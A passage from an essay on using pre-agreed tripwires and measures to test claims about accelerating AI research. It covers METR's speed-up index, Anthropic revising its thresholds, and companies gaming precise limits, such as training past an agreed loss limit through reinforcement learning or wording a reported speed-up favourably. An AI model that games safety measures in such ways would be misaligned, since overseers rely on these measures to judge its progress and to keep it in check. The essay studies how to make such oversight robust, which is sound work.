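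The tests may stop tracking progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If models reach the top of the index, the measured pace could slow while real progress continues, and Peter would become more confident for a bad reason.

Peter could also make an excuse if the tripwire triggers. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and he could say that real research is messier. He already knew this when he wrote down his 40% and 8%, so he should not count it again, but nobody can force him to agree.

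Anthropic could change the rule. It has revised its thresholds or their required responses seven times, and no court would enforce this promise unless the company signed a contract or a legislature adopted the terms. Anthropic would also be most tempted to change the rule when the action fell due. If progress were three times as fast, a 90-day delay would cover about as much progress as nine months at the old rate. Anthropic could keep working with its existing models meanwhile, so it would lose less than nine months, but its managers might still consider the loss too great.

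### Precise measures and gaming

A company that knows exactly what a tripwire measures can try to stay below the limit without becoming any safer. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss (how poorly a model predicts text after its initial training) and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

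In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which they learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore stop at the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable.

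Companies can also take advantage of a precise limit when they describe a result. Anthropic's public report in August, for example, put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Requiring the judge to publish the estimate and its range would make it harder for companies to use a limit this way.

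Using several measures helps too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three, covering how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would check them.

Vague terms are no protection, since Sweden's nuclear inspectorate could approve the industry's plan simply by reading the law generously. Manipulating a measurement takes more work than reinterpreting a vague term, and it leaves evidence that an evaluator inside the company might find. Some responses to the incentive would be welcome. If Anthropic really slowed its research to stay below a threefold pace, the tripwire would achieve part of its purpose without triggering.

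### Refusing to update after a poor test

Killingsworth was right that a war had helped to lower unemployment, and critics of the British maize trials were right that farmers would soon lose atrazine. Someone who sees a serious flaw in a test should give its result less weight, so a rule that forced everyone to accept every result would make their beliefs less accurate.

People should include any doubts they already have about a test in their original estimates. Suppose Peter thinks there is a 50% chance that the index is a poor guide to real progress. If it is a poor guide, he thinks the tripwire has a 20% chance of triggering and the pace has a 40% chance of falling below double, whether or not the claim is true. With this doubt included, his confidence in the claim should rise to only 27% if the tripwire triggers, instead of 47%, and fall to only 10% if the pace drops below double, instead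 of 6%. If he discounts the test only when it goes against him, he is really objecting to the result.

Some flaws come to light later, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". It is fairest to rule on such mistakes before anyone knows which side they help. One arbiter in the study by Isch and colleagues analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, and the British crop scientists kept their results secret until they had finished. METR could seal its estimate while a second reviewer checked the data and the code, and Ruth and Peter could raise objections until the estimate was unsealed.

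### Low stakes as the real explanation

Caplan could lose an exam bet without giving up his career, his politics or his views on economic growth, but the Swedish parties had more at stake over nuclear power. Perhaps people agree to clear terms and a quick ruling only when they have little to lose. If so, those features would help little in a harder dispute. Isch and colleagues suspect that academics behave similarly, and that scholars who fear their theories will fail may avoid joint tests.

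A few hand-picked cases cannot rule this out. The British crop trials are the best evidence against it, because the companies and the government both had a lot to lose, and a large, careful experiment still stopped two crops. But the trials changed policy without changing the leading advocates' positions. The evidence that these features help persuade people with a great deal at stake is weak. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main champions refuse to take part. In AI, this might mean asking a company's researchers, rather than its chief executive, for their probabilities.

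An experiment could separate the effect of at least one feature from the effect of the stakes. The Forecasting Research Institute has already put the same question to the same panel twice. Next time it could ask a random half of the panel to write down beforehand how various results would change their answers, then check whether that half changed their answers more after a surprising result. The two halves would have equally strong views and equally large reputations to protect, so low stakes would be unlikely to explain a difference between them.
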